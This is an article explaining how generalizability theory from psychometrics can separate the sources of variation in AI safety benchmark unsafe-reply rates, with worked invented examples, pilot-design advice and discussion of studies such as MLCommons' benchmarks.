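# Generalizability theory for AI safety scores: measuring how much hazard, phrasing, persona, language and sampling noise contribute

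## What generalizability theory says about a safety score

Generalizability theory is a branch of psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement. It is used to study how much a score depends on the particular conditions of the test. The scores' variation is split into a part for each source, such as the questions in an exam or the people who mark it, and those parts are used to work out how precise a different test would be. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1960s, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models, including to scores for how often a model gives unsafe replies.

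In an invented example, an evaluator sends a model 200 requests for help with fraud, and 12 of the replies (6%) are unsafe. The evaluator then rephrases the same requests as hypothetical questions, and 11% of the replies are unsafe. When the requests are rephrased as curt orders, the figure is 3%. The model and the hazard category (the kind of harm the requests concern) are the same in all three tests, so it is unclear which figure should count as the model's score.

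### How a benchmark arrives at its number

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the replies. Its builders start from a base request, such as how to forge a bank statement, and write it as a specific text, called a wording. Each wording is in one language and may use the voice of a persona, such as a nurse, a student or a police officer. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and full instructions the next. Each repeated reply to the same prompt is called a replicate. A judge, which may be another model, a purpose-built classifier or a person, labels each reply safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the average of these labels, counting unsafe as 1 and safe as 0.

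In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 used the share of replies in one of two categories as their main or only measure. Benchmarks typically report this share without a margin of error, even though another team making equally sensible choices of wording and judge would have got a different figure.

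### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older account of test scores, writes an observed score X as a true score T plus an error E:

X = T + E

T is the average score that endless repetitions of the test would give, and E is the difference between today's result and that average. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module that first appeared in 1992, describes E as a single undifferentiated term. E would include the jump from 6% to 11% in the fraud example, a disagreement between two judges, and the randomness in how the model samples its words. An evaluator who knows only the size of E cannot tell whether to write more prompts or hire more judges.

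Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of generalizability*, redefined reliability as how well one can generalize from a single observation to the universe of observations that could have been made in its place. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe this as the first article on the theory. The first comprehensive treatment was the book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, by Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972). According to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, most researchers date the theory from the book, though the research behind it was done mainly in the 1960s.

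Cronbach's generalizability theory differs from classical theory in two ways. First, it uses methods from the analysis of variance to replace E with several terms, one for each source of variation and one for each combination of sources. Second, it broadens what counts as repeating a test. Many results in classical theory assume that repetitions use parallel forms, which are tests with equal means and other matching properties. Generalizability theory requires only that each form be a random draw from the same stock of conditions, so two sets of fraud prompts can serve as repetitions of each other even if one set is harder to refuse. The investigator has to say what the stock contains. Lee and Harris (2025) stress in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that no choice is universally correct, and add that users of classical theory often make this choice without noticing, simply by picking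 a formula.

### The vocabulary

A **facet** is a set of similar measurement conditions, any of which the evaluator would accept. Wording, persona, language and judge are all facets. A **cell** is one combination of conditions, such as fraud requests from a student persona in Hindi. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists the main sources of variation in AI evaluation: prompt format, random sampling of replies, disagreement among judges, and the selection of test items from a larger domain.

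The **object of measurement** is whatever the score is meant to describe. In an examination, it is the test-taker. In a safety evaluation, it is usually a model, or a model's behaviour in one hazard category. Variation among objects of measurement is the signal, so the theory does not usually count them as a facet.

The **universe score** is the average score that the object of measurement would obtain over all the conditions to which the evaluator wants to generalize. For the fraud prompts, if the evaluator cares about requests in any ordinary phrasing, the model's universe score is its average over all such phrasings, and 6%, 11% and 3% are three rough estimates of it. A second evaluator who cares only about hypothetical questions wants a different universe score, and neither evaluator is wrong. A true score is an average whose value depends on what the investigator averages over, and Lee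 and Harris reject the idea that it is a fixed fact about the person.

Under that definition, the universe score includes any error shared by every judge the evaluator would accept. If all of them wrongly label frank medical advice as unsafe, a generalizability analysis won't reveal the mistake, because their labels agree. Psychometricians treat this as a problem of validity (whether the test measures the right thing), and a reliable score can still have it.

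Two facets are **crossed** when every level of one is paired with every level of the other. If each of five models receives each of 200 prompts, models and prompts are crossed, written m × i. One facet is **nested** in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Wordings are nested in base requests, since a text that asks how to forge a bank statement cannot also be a wording of a request for malware. An evaluator can apply a style of asking, such as the hypothetical question, to every base request, so styles and base requests can be crossed. Nesting loses information. If each prompt has its own judges, an evaluator cannot tell from the data whether a judge is harsh in general or only about that prompt.

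A facet is **random** when its levels stand for a larger set, and **fixed** when they are the only ones of interest. Two hundred fraud prompts are normally a sample of the fraud requests that people might make, so the prompt facet is random. A company that will deploy one safety classifier, and only wants to know how replies fare under it, can treat the judge as fixed. The choice depends on what the score should represent, but at least one facet has to be random. If all of them were fixed, every repetition of the test would use identical conditions and the error would be zero by definition, and Brennan remarks that no measurement is that precise.

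A **variance component** is the variance that one source contributes to a single observation. Take the case where several models (m) answer the same prompts (i, for items) and the same judges (j) label every reply. The score of one model on one prompt from one judge is then a grand mean μ plus seven effects:

X(mij) = μ + ν(m) + ν(i) + ν(j) + ν(mi) + ν(mj) + ν(ij) + ν(mij)

The effects are uncorrelated, so the total variance is the sum of seven components, σ²(m) to σ²(mij). The component for models, σ²(m), is the variance that models' scores would have if each were averaged over every acceptable prompt and judge. The interaction component σ²(mi) is large when different models fail on different prompts.

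### Two kinds of error

In another invented case, model A has an unsafe rate of 10% on one set of prompts and model B has a rate of 6%. On a second, harder set, both rates are six points higher, at 16% and 12%, so the gap between the models is still four points. Model B is safer on both sets, but its rate is below a limit of 10% only on the first. On a third set, A's rate is 9% and B's is 14%, so the order is reversed.

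**Absolute error** is the difference between a model's observed score and its universe score. It matters whenever someone reads the level of a score, for instance against a limit. **Relative error** is the corresponding difference after subtracting the average of all the models from both, so anything that shifts every model equally drops out. It matters for comparisons. In symbols, with X(m) for the observed average of model m, X̄ for the expected average of all models under the same prompts and judges, μ(m) for the universe score and μ for the mean of the universe scores:

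Δ(m) = X(m) − μ(m)

δ(m) = [X(m) − X̄] − [μ(m) − μ]

The table adapts Brennan's account of which components enter which error. Its last column shows what happens if the evaluator declares the prompts fixed.

| Component | What it reflects in a safety evaluation | Prompts and judges random | Prompts fixed, judges random |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(m) | Some models give more unsafe replies on average | Universe score | Universe score |
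| σ²(i) | Some prompts draw more unsafe replies from models in general | Absolute error | Drops out |
| σ²(j) | Some judges label more replies unsafe | Absolute error | Absolute error |
| σ²(mi) | A prompt catches out one model and not another | Both errors | Universe score |
| σ²(mj) | A judge is harsher on one model than on the rest | Both errors | Both errors |
| σ²(ij) | A judge is harsher about some prompts | Absolute error | Absolute error |
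| σ²(mij) | Everything left over, including chance differences between replies | Both errors | Both errors |

These components describe single observations, and a benchmark reports averages. Averaging over n(i) prompts and n(j) judges shrinks each component by the number of conditions it involves. With both facets random, the two error variances are:

σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/n(i) + σ²(mj)/n(j) + σ²(mij)/[n(i)·n(j)]

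σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(i)/n(i) + σ²(j)/n(j) + σ²(ij)/[n(i)·n(j)]

Relative error variance can therefore never exceed absolute error variance. An evaluator obtains the variance components from a pilot study, called a G-study (G for generalizability). The evaluator can then put any planned numbers of prompts and judges into the formulas, which is called a design projection, or D-study (D for decision).

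### The two coefficients

Each kind of error has a coefficient between 0 and 1. If σ²(τ) stands for the variance of the universe scores, the **generalizability coefficient** is

Eρ² = σ²(τ) / [σ²(τ) + σ²(δ)]

and the **dependability coefficient** is

Φ = σ²(τ) / [σ²(τ) + σ²(Δ)]

Eρ² is the reliability of comparisons between models, and Φ is the reliability of their score levels. Brennan works through a hypothetical writing test in which each person writes on three topics and two raters mark every essay. The universe-score variance is 0.25, the relative error variance 0.09 and the absolute error variance 0.12, which gives Eρ² = 0.74 and Φ = 0.68. If the three topics are treated as fixed, part of the error variance becomes universe-score variance, and Eρ² rises to 0.88. The test is no better than before, and the investigator can now draw conclusions only about those three topics.

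In the same example, classical theory's single error term leads it to overestimate the benefit of a longer test. The Spearman–Brown formula, the classical rule for lengthening a test, predicts that doubling the topics from three to six will raise the reliability from 0.74 to 0.85, but the decomposed calculation gives 0.82. The formula halves all of the error, including the part that comes from raters disagreeing over particular writers, which extra topics don't reduce.

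Both coefficients also depend on how much the models differ. Five models with almost the same universe score will produce a low Eρ² even if the test measures each of them precisely, because σ²(τ) is small. The absolute standard error of measurement, which is the square root of σ²(Δ), avoids this problem and is in the same units as the unsafe rate. Usage of the coefficients' names varies, so a name alone doesn't identify the formula. Stanford AIMS Lab first uses "generalizability coefficient" for a ratio whose denominator includes the variance of item difficulty, which makes it a form of Φ. It uses the definition given here only later in the chapter.

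### What the method adds to familiar statistics

Generalizability theory estimates how much wording and other conditions of a test affect a safety score, and so how much error each would leave in a score from a test of a given size. It uses much of the same arithmetic as an ordinary analysis of variance, which usually ends in F-tests of whether an effect exists at all. Those tests are seldom useful for a safety score, because wording almost certainly has some effect. A large enough evaluation will make even a trivial effect statistically significant, while a small pilot can miss one that matters.

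In the fraud example, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around 6% of 200 replies runs from 2.7% to 9.3%, or about 3.3 percentage points either way. The 11% that the evaluator found with hypothetical questions lies outside it. The calculation is correct, but all 200 prompts shared one style, so the spread among them holds no information about other styles. Ten times as many prompts would narrow the interval to about one point either way without adding that information. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also computes its interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but builds the standard error from every source of variance that the pilot could identify. The variance due to style would be divided by the number of styles before being added to the other sources, so a test with only one style would include all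 of it.

Applications to language models are recent. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used the models as raters of students' answers in a Chinese-language examination. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) made models the object of measurement for safety scores, with benchmarks and scaffolds (the software around a model) as random facets, and *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applied the same approach to the preferences that models express. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also takes the AI system as its object, and criticizes earlier applications for taking the test item instead. Differences between prompts are what the study is trying to measure when the item is the object, but they are error in the level of the system's score when the system is the object.

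## Deciding what the score should stand for and building the pilot

Before collecting data for a generalizability analysis, an evaluator must decide what the score describes and which test conditions represent a larger set. These decisions determine which variance components count as error. They also determine what the pilot must contain, because later calculations cannot recover a component that the pilot's layout did not isolate.

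### What the score describes

A safety score can describe a model overall, its performance in one hazard category, or its profile, which is the pattern of its scores across categories. In an invented example, model A gives unsafe replies to 10% of fraud requests and 2% of self-harm requests, and model B's rates are swapped. If the two categories have equal weight, both models score 6% overall. A hospital concerned about self-harm would need the category scores to see that model B gives unsafe replies to those requests five times as often as model A.

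The signal for an overall score is σ²(m), the variance among models. For a score in one hazard, it is the variance among models within that hazard, so each hazard needs its own analysis. For a profile, it is σ²(mh), the variance from the interaction between model and hazard. This interaction accounts for the entire difference between A and B.

An overall score also needs weights. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial benchmark from a consortium of companies and universities, with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. Because 27,250 of the prompts (63%) concern hate, a plain average over all of them would mostly reflect the hate prompts. The consortium graded each category separately and gave each model the worst of its seven grades. A good average therefore can't hide one bad category, but an unlucky result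 in any single category can set the overall grade.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* is an example of a study whose object of measurement is a profile. It covers 15 outcomes that bear on a model's own treatment, such as shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Eight models faced each outcome through five question formats, which the study calls instruments:

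- a forced choice between two described states
- a series of offers in which the model collects points until a cost, stated in numbers, puts it off
- the same series with the cost described in words
- a direct request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a request to predict a choice that the model is about to make.

With five repetitions, this took 11,400 scored calls. The study wanted to know whether a model's ordering of the 15 outcomes would survive a change of format. Its signal is therefore the interaction of model and outcome, σ²(mo). The error comes from the three-way interaction with format (f) and from the variation between repetitions (e):

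Eρ² = σ²(mo) / [σ²(mo) + σ²(mfo)/n(f) + σ²(e)/(n(f)·n(r))]

The estimates were 0.028 for the signal, 0.196 for the three-way interaction and 0.328 for the repetitions. Five formats and five repetitions give a coefficient of 0.348, and one of each gives 0.051. Doubling the repetitions would raise the coefficient only from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

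Of the variance that distinguished one model's ordering from another's, 87.6% changed with the format. To check whether noisy scoring could explain this, the study simulated 200 data sets in which the format had no effect. The same share averaged 27.8% in the simulations and never exceeded 44.2%.

Choosing a profile had two drawbacks. The five formats produce scores in different units, so the study standardized the scores for each model within each format. This sets the differences between models' average scores to zero, so the results cannot show whether one model accepts these outcomes more readily than another overall. An evaluator who standardized safety scores in the same way would lose the models' overall unsafe rates. The coefficient for the whole profile also hides large differences between outcomes. Human oversight alone had a coefficient of 0.894, but for four outcomes, including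 the deletion of a model's weights, the study could not detect any stable difference between models.

### Which facets are random

The table gives a reasonable starting choice for each facet in a safety evaluation and shows when the other choice would be right.

| Facet | Usual choice | When to choose otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Fixed, because the list of categories is the policy that the score covers | Random if the categories are a sample of harms in general |
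| Base request | Random, because people will make requests that are not in the test | Fixed if the aim is to see whether an update changed the replies to these same requests |
| Style | Random, because people ask in many manners | Fixed if the score is only about named styles |
| Wording | Random | Fixed if a product sends the model one set text |
| Persona | Random if the personas stand for the public | Fixed if the product has a few known groups of users |
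| Language | Fixed, because a developer usually launches in named languages | Random if the claim is about languages in general |
| Judge | Random if any competent judge would do | Fixed if one classifier will make the decisions in use |
| Replicate | Random, because no single reply matters for its own sake | None |

The choice can change the error a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model has an unsafe rate of 8% in one hazard. The variance of a single label is then 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. Let base requests contribute 0.0200 of this, styles 0.0016, and everything else 0.0520. The evaluator uses 100 base requests in each of four styles, with one reply to each prompt. If the styles are random, the error variance of the unsafe rate is

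0.0200/100 + 0.0016/4 + 0.0520/400 = 0.00073

and the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. If the styles are fixed, the middle term drops out and the standard error is 1.8 points. With 1,000 base requests the figures would be 2.1 points and 0.6 points. Styles account for only 2% of the variance of a single label, but more base requests do nothing to reduce that part of the error, so it dominates in a large test.

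Treating a facet as fixed when the claim extends beyond the conditions tested makes the confidence interval too narrow, and the problem grows with the size of the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* showed this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. The study computed 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one judging prompt, then checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. At 100 comparisons the intervals performed reasonably well. At 2,000 they contained the average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for a single judge and prompt.

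Researchers disagree about whether to treat judges as fixed or as a sample. *Ask Which, Not How Good* counts the interaction between systems and judges as error that only more judges can reduce, which in effect makes its judges a sample. The Chatbot Arena study treats judges as fixed, because evaluators pick them deliberately and rarely want to generalize to a population of judges. It also treats temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, as fixed, and compares it to a dose. But its intervals include the variance for new judges and temperatures, so in its simulations they contained the average for a fixed panel 99% to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%. An evaluator who treats the judge as fixed should leave the judge's variance out of the interval and state which judge the score belongs to.

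A facet can also end up fixed because a study tests only one level of it. The preference study planned to vary the deployment context, the way the prompt framed the model as an entity, and small perturbations of the text, but it ran each at a single level. Its design table lists all three, so readers can see which effects the results cannot separate. MLCommons v0.5 was likewise limited to English and to one use case, an adult chatting with a general-purpose assistant. If the claim extends to other languages, language belongs in the error term, but a test in one language cannot estimate how much error it contributes.

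### This benchmark or the wider set of requests

An important choice is whether to treat the prompts themselves as fixed or random. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the two results separate names in its 2026 publication AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that publication, defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions included in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. In generalizability theory, the questions are fixed for benchmark accuracy and random for generalized accuracy. The same distinction applies to an unsafe rate.

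For n prompts with r replies each, the error variance of the unsafe rate is:

- on this benchmark: σ²(within)/(n·r)
- on the wider set: σ²(between)/n + σ²(within)/(n·r)

Here σ²(within) is the variance among replies to the same prompt, and σ²(between) is the variance in unsafe rates from one prompt to another. Suppose the benchmark has 200 prompts and an unsafe rate of 6%, with a between-prompt variance of 0.0400 and a within-prompt variance of 0.0164 (both variances are invented). One reply to each prompt gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for this benchmark and 1.7 points for the wider set. Ten replies to each prompt reduce the first to 0.3 points but the second only to 1.4, because extra replies don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only these 200 prompts.

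NIST compared ways of computing the intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. NIST also fitted generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression with random effects, to results from 22 models and three benchmarks. These gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions about the data.

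Two sets of questions can have the same average score but different proportions of variance between questions and between replies to the same question. In NIST's data, models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of questions about whether arguments were logically valid. Their answers to each table question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. Extra replies would therefore help less with the tables than with the arguments, and extra questions would help more.

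What a score is meant to stand for can determine whether a ranking holds up. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, shows intervals that reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* added the variation between tasks and between the software harnesses that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

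A safety claim should normally cover the wider set of possible prompts from which the test's prompts are drawn, but those prompts may be a poor sample of it. No formula can correct for a kind of request that the test's builders never thought of.

### Crossing, nesting and repeating

A pilot should cross the facets whose effects the evaluator wants to separate. A workable design nests base requests within hazards and crosses them with styles, personas and languages, so each base request appears in every combination of the three. Every model receives the same prompts. The layout is m × (b:h) × s × p × l, where b:h denotes base requests within hazards.

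MLCommons v0.5 lacks this crossing. Its prompts represent typical, malicious and vulnerable users, but the vulnerable user appears only in the suicide and self-harm category, and the malicious user appears in every other category. The personas also have different base requests. For activities in the non-violent crimes category, for instance, the benchmark has 25 requests for the typical user and 70 different ones for the malicious user. Vidgen and colleagues found that many models gave more unsafe replies to malicious and vulnerable users than to typical ones, but some of that gap could come from the requests themselves, which a crossed design would keep the same for every persona.

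Wordings are harder to place in the design because each text in practice belongs to one style and one language, as well as one base request. A curt order in Hindi, for example, cannot also be a hypothetical question in English. If each combination of request, style and language has only one text, the evaluator cannot separate the effect of its wording from the interaction of those three factors. Separating them requires at least two texts for some combinations.

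The same problem arises with replies. Consider two invented models, each with an unsafe rate of 10%. Model C always gives an unsafe reply to one prompt in ten and never to the rest. Model D has a 10% chance of giving an unsafe reply to any prompt. With one reply per prompt, their results look alike. With two, C's labels always agree, while D's disagree on 18% of the prompts (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). All of C's variation is between prompts, so repeating a prompt adds no information, whereas all of D's is chance, so a repeated prompt is as informative as a new one.

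With only one reply per combination, the highest-order interaction therefore can't be separated from noise. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the estimated probability for each combination is then either 0 or 1, so an unusual effect of one item on one model looks the same as an unlucky draw. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per combination for this reason. Two are enough to separate the components, and a pilot can repeat only some combinations, provided that they are spread across all the hazards. In an analysis of prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' later benchmark, the variance between repeated judgements ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes, so an estimate from one category would have been badly wrong for another.

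The evaluator should also plan for missing cells. The preference study needed a score in every cell, but 158 of its 3,000 cells had none. The gaps were concentrated in three models, and the balanced analysis had to drop all three, leaving 62.5% of the cells. One of these models, Hermes, had reached the length limit on 32.4% of its responses. A short trial run would show whether the limit is too low. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent problems are a reply that breaks off early, a filter that returns nothing, and a judge that gives no usable label. The evaluator needs a rule for each before seeing the results, because dropping a blocked reply gives a different unsafe rate from counting it as safe. The preference study also completed one full round of calls before starting the next, so that if the budget ran out, it would lose a whole repetition rather than have scattered gaps.

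### Checking that the variants ask for the same thing

Variation between prompts counts as measurement error only if the prompts measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires prompt variants to share the same task or rubric, inserted benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

The study's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shows how much can depend on this rule. Four variants of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all the components involving the prompt together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so models wrote longer replies, many of which hit the length limit before giving an answer. The study excluded this variant because it had changed the answer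 format. Keeping it and marking the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share due to the prompt to 70%.

Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the 70% mostly reflects a length limit and is weak evidence of what the models know. Real users often leave out such instructions, so incomplete instructions are worth studying as a separate condition, with a length limit that lets the models finish. But evaluators shouldn't mix them with paraphrases and report the result as sensitivity to wording. They also have to decide which variants to exclude before they see the scores, because otherwise they could pick whichever share suits their argument.

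Rewording a safety prompt can change the kind of harm it tests, even when the formatting is sound. MLCommons v0.5 puts each base request that describes an activity into 11 types of interaction. "How do I run an online scam?" is a request for instructions, and an unsafe reply provides them. "I once tried to run an online scam" contains no request, and an unsafe reply might congratulate the user. Both are worth testing, but a difference in their unsafe rates partly reflects the difference between two kinds of harm. An evaluator who wants a style facet should include only different ways of asking for the same help.

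A simple check is to show each variant to a reader who hasn't seen the base request and ask what information would satisfy it. If the reader's answer differs from the answer for the base request, the variant needs rewriting or belongs under another request. The reader should also confirm that the judge's rubric applies unchanged. For translations, the reader must be fluent in the language. Personas need particular care because they can change what counts as a safe reply. For example, a pharmacist who asks about a lethal dose may have a legitimate need that an anonymous user has not shown.

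This question of equivalence also limits what the preference study can establish. If a forced choice and an exchange rate measure the same preference, 87.6% is the share that depends on the instrument. If they measure different things, part of that share is a real difference between two constructs. Four of the outcomes fitted the verbal scale poorly because they varied in probability, delay, duration or count. Removing them lowered the estimate to 77.7%, still far above the simulated range. The result is therefore robust to that mismatch, but whether the two methods measure the same preference remains open.

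### Counting independent requests

The 43,090 prompts in MLCommons v0.5 come from 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", and 32 templates. Vidgen and colleagues built them this way to cover many types of interaction and to test robustness. The method makes prompts easy to produce, but there are far fewer separate requests than prompts. The hate category has 27,250 prompts but only 100 fragments. Most of the expansion comes from inserting the names of different protected groups into the same sentences.

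Counting every such prompt as independent evidence is false replication. The benchmark's reference model had an unsafe rate of 1.3% for hate. If all 27,250 prompts were independent, the standard error would be 0.07 percentage points. If every prompt from one fragment drew the same label, the test would in effect contain 100 prompts and the standard error would be 1.1 points, about 16 times as large. The truth lies somewhere between, and depends on the correlation ρ between labels that share a fragment. For clusters of k prompts each, the effective number of prompts is

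n(eff) = n / [1 + (k − 1)·ρ]

With a hypothetical correlation of 0.1 and an average of 272.5 prompts per fragment, the hate category would provide about as much information as 970 independent prompts, and the standard error would be close to 0.4 points. This formula assumes clusters of equal size. The actual clusters are very unequal, with 50 fragments accounting for 26,410 prompts, so the effective number would be even lower. An analysis that treats the fragment as the base request and the template as a crossed facet accounts for this clustering directly.

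The consortium called v0.5 a proof of concept and warned against using it to assess real systems. It acknowledged that the templates lacked diversity, and planned to add AI-generated prompts checked by humans and perhaps to withhold some prompts from publication. Its successor, AILuminate, covers 12 hazard categories. Several judges together labelled the replies in version 1.0, and a single evaluator trained by MLCommons has labelled them since version 1.2. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, no benchmark in its survey, including AILuminate, separates the variance due to prompts, temperature and interactions. The paper's own analysis of AILuminate uses only 141 items, which are replies from four models to 36 demonstration prompts, an average of three per hazard.

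Other facets can contain false replication too. In the preference study, results from the forced choice correlated at 0.99 with results from the prediction of that choice, and the two series of offers correlated at 0.86 with each other. Correlations between the forced choice and the two series were close to zero or negative. The five formats therefore amounted to roughly three distinct ones. The projection that 38 formats would give a coefficient of 0.80 assumes that the new formats are as varied as the old ones, so it does not hold for 38 variations on a forced choice. Likewise, five styles that are all polite questions will make a model look steadier than it is.

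### An example pilot

This invented layout would suit an evaluator who wants to compare five models on four hazards and know how precise each unsafe rate is. The hazards are fixed, and each has eight base requests, for 32 in total. The evaluator crosses these requests with five styles, four personas and two languages, which gives 40 combinations per request. Styles and personas are random, but languages are fixed, partly because a variance estimated from two languages would rest on a single difference.

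Two base requests drawn at random from each hazard form a repeated block. Each of these requests has two wordings for every combination, and the models reply twice to each prompt. The other 24 base requests have one wording and one reply.

| Part of the pilot | Base requests | Prompts per base request | Replies per prompt | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main block | 24 | 40 | 1 | 960 |
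| Repeated block | 8 | 80 | 2 | 1,280 |
| Total | 32 | – | – | 2,240 |

Testing five models takes 11,200 calls. If three judges label every reply, they make 33,600 judgements, which require no further calls to the models under test. The number of calls should be manageable, since the preference study made 11,528 in 102 minutes. Writing and checking the prompts will take longer than making the calls. If each persona is a fixed opening sentence that the evaluator can attach to any text, the 1,600 prompts need 400 separate texts, 200 in each language.

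An evaluator with a single model can run the same layout with 2,240 calls. This is enough to estimate the standard error of that model's unsafe rates, but not the generalizability or dependability coefficient, because both require the variance among models. If 2,240 calls are too many, removing a facet and reporting the removal is better than keeping every facet at two levels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends a small pilot over the factors that will vary in deployment, and reports that one or two of them usually accounted for most of the variance. In one of its checks, a small sample led to the same broad advice about design as a run eight times as large. The pilot has to show which sources contribute most of the variance, and the evaluator can then use its estimates to set the size of the final test.

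## Estimating the variance components

Every average in a pilot's results mixes real differences with error, so an evaluator has to separate the two to estimate the variance components. For a small, complete table, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. If the pilot has several facets and an uneven layout, the evaluator needs to fit a statistical model, but the reasoning is the same.

### Working a small table by hand

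In an invented pilot, three models reply ten times to each of four base requests. The entries are unsafe rates.

| Model | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The analysis of variance starts with a mean square for each source of variation. This is a sum of squared differences divided by its degrees of freedom, which is the number of those differences that can vary independently. For the models, the differences are between each model's average and the overall average of 0.3. The sum of their squares is multiplied by four, because each model average covers four requests, and divided by two degrees of freedom:

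MS(m) = 4 × [(−0.2)² + 0² + 0.2²] / 2 = 0.16

The calculation for the requests is the same, except that each request average covers three models and there are three degrees of freedom:

MS(i) = 3 × [(−0.1)² + (−0.1)² + 0.3² + (−0.1)²] / 3 = 0.12

The residual is the part of each entry that the averages don't explain. Model C is 0.2 above the overall average and request 2 is 0.1 below it, so the expected rate for that pair is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. The actual rate is 0.5, which leaves a residual of 0.1. The squares of all 12 residuals add up to 0.08, with six degrees of freedom:

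MS(mi) = 0.08 / 6 = 0.0133

The mean squares for models and requests each contain some residual variance as well as the component of interest. If the models and requests are random samples, their expected values, as Stanford AIMS Lab sets them out, are:

E[MS(m)] = σ²(mi,e) + 4σ²(m)

E[MS(i)] = σ²(mi,e) + 3σ²(i)

E[MS(mi)] = σ²(mi,e)

The symbol σ²(mi,e) stands for the interaction between model and request together with chance differences between replies. Replacing the expected values with the observed ones and solving gives the three components:

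σ²(m) = (0.16 − 0.0133) / 4 = 0.0367

σ²(i) = (0.12 − 0.0133) / 3 = 0.0356

σ²(mi,e) = 0.0133

The subtraction removes error that would otherwise be counted as a difference between models. The three model averages (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) have a variance of 0.04. Even identical models would have slightly different averages over four requests, and this accounts for 0.0133/4 = 0.0033 of the variance. The remaining 0.0367 is the estimated variance due to real differences between the models.

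The two coefficients follow from the components:

Eρ² = 0.0367 / (0.0367 + 0.0033) = 0.92

Φ = 0.0367 / (0.0367 + 0.0033 + 0.0089) = 0.75

The extra 0.0089 in Φ is the request component divided by the four requests. All three models have their highest unsafe rate on request 3, so including or omitting a request like it shifts every model's level. Without request 3, the average unsafe rates would fall from 10%, 30% and 50% to 3%, 20% and 37%. The order would stay the same and the gaps would shrink only from 20 points to 17, but model B's unsafe rate would fall by a third. The standard error is 5.8 percentage points for comparisons and 11.1 points for levels.

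Eρ² and Φ are close when no condition of the test shifts everyone's score. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, Gui (2026) studied 300 candidates who each wrote two answers in an English examination. Twenty-four automated systems scored every answer. Scores for particular candidates differed between systems, but no system gave much higher scores overall than the rest and neither task was much harder, so Eρ² (0.773) and Φ (0.763) were close.

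### Negative estimates

Each cell in the invented table has ten replies, so the residual can be split further. The variation among replies within each cell implies that chance alone should add about 0.0163 to the variance of a rate based on ten replies. Subtracting this from the residual gives an estimate of 0.0133 − 0.0163 = −0.0030 for the interaction between model and request.

A variance component estimated by subtraction can come out negative, although a true variance cannot be. A negative estimate usually means that the true component is small and the pilot is too small to measure it. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero, as Gui did before calculating the coefficients. This biases the estimates slightly upwards on average, because it raises the negative ones and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

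A zero that replaces a negative estimate is weak evidence that the component is absent. With three models and four requests, an interaction large enough to matter could easily go unnoticed, so a report should list which estimates were negative. A large negative estimate may mean that the statistical model is wrong, for example because it leaves out a facet that links some of the replies.

### A model for more facets

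For a single model under test, an evaluator can write each label in the previous section's example pilot as

X = μ(hl) + ν(b) + ν(s) + ν(p) + ν(bs) + ν(bp) + ν(bl) + ν(hs) + ν(hp) + ν(sp) + ν(sl) + ν(pl) + ν(w) + ν(wp) + e

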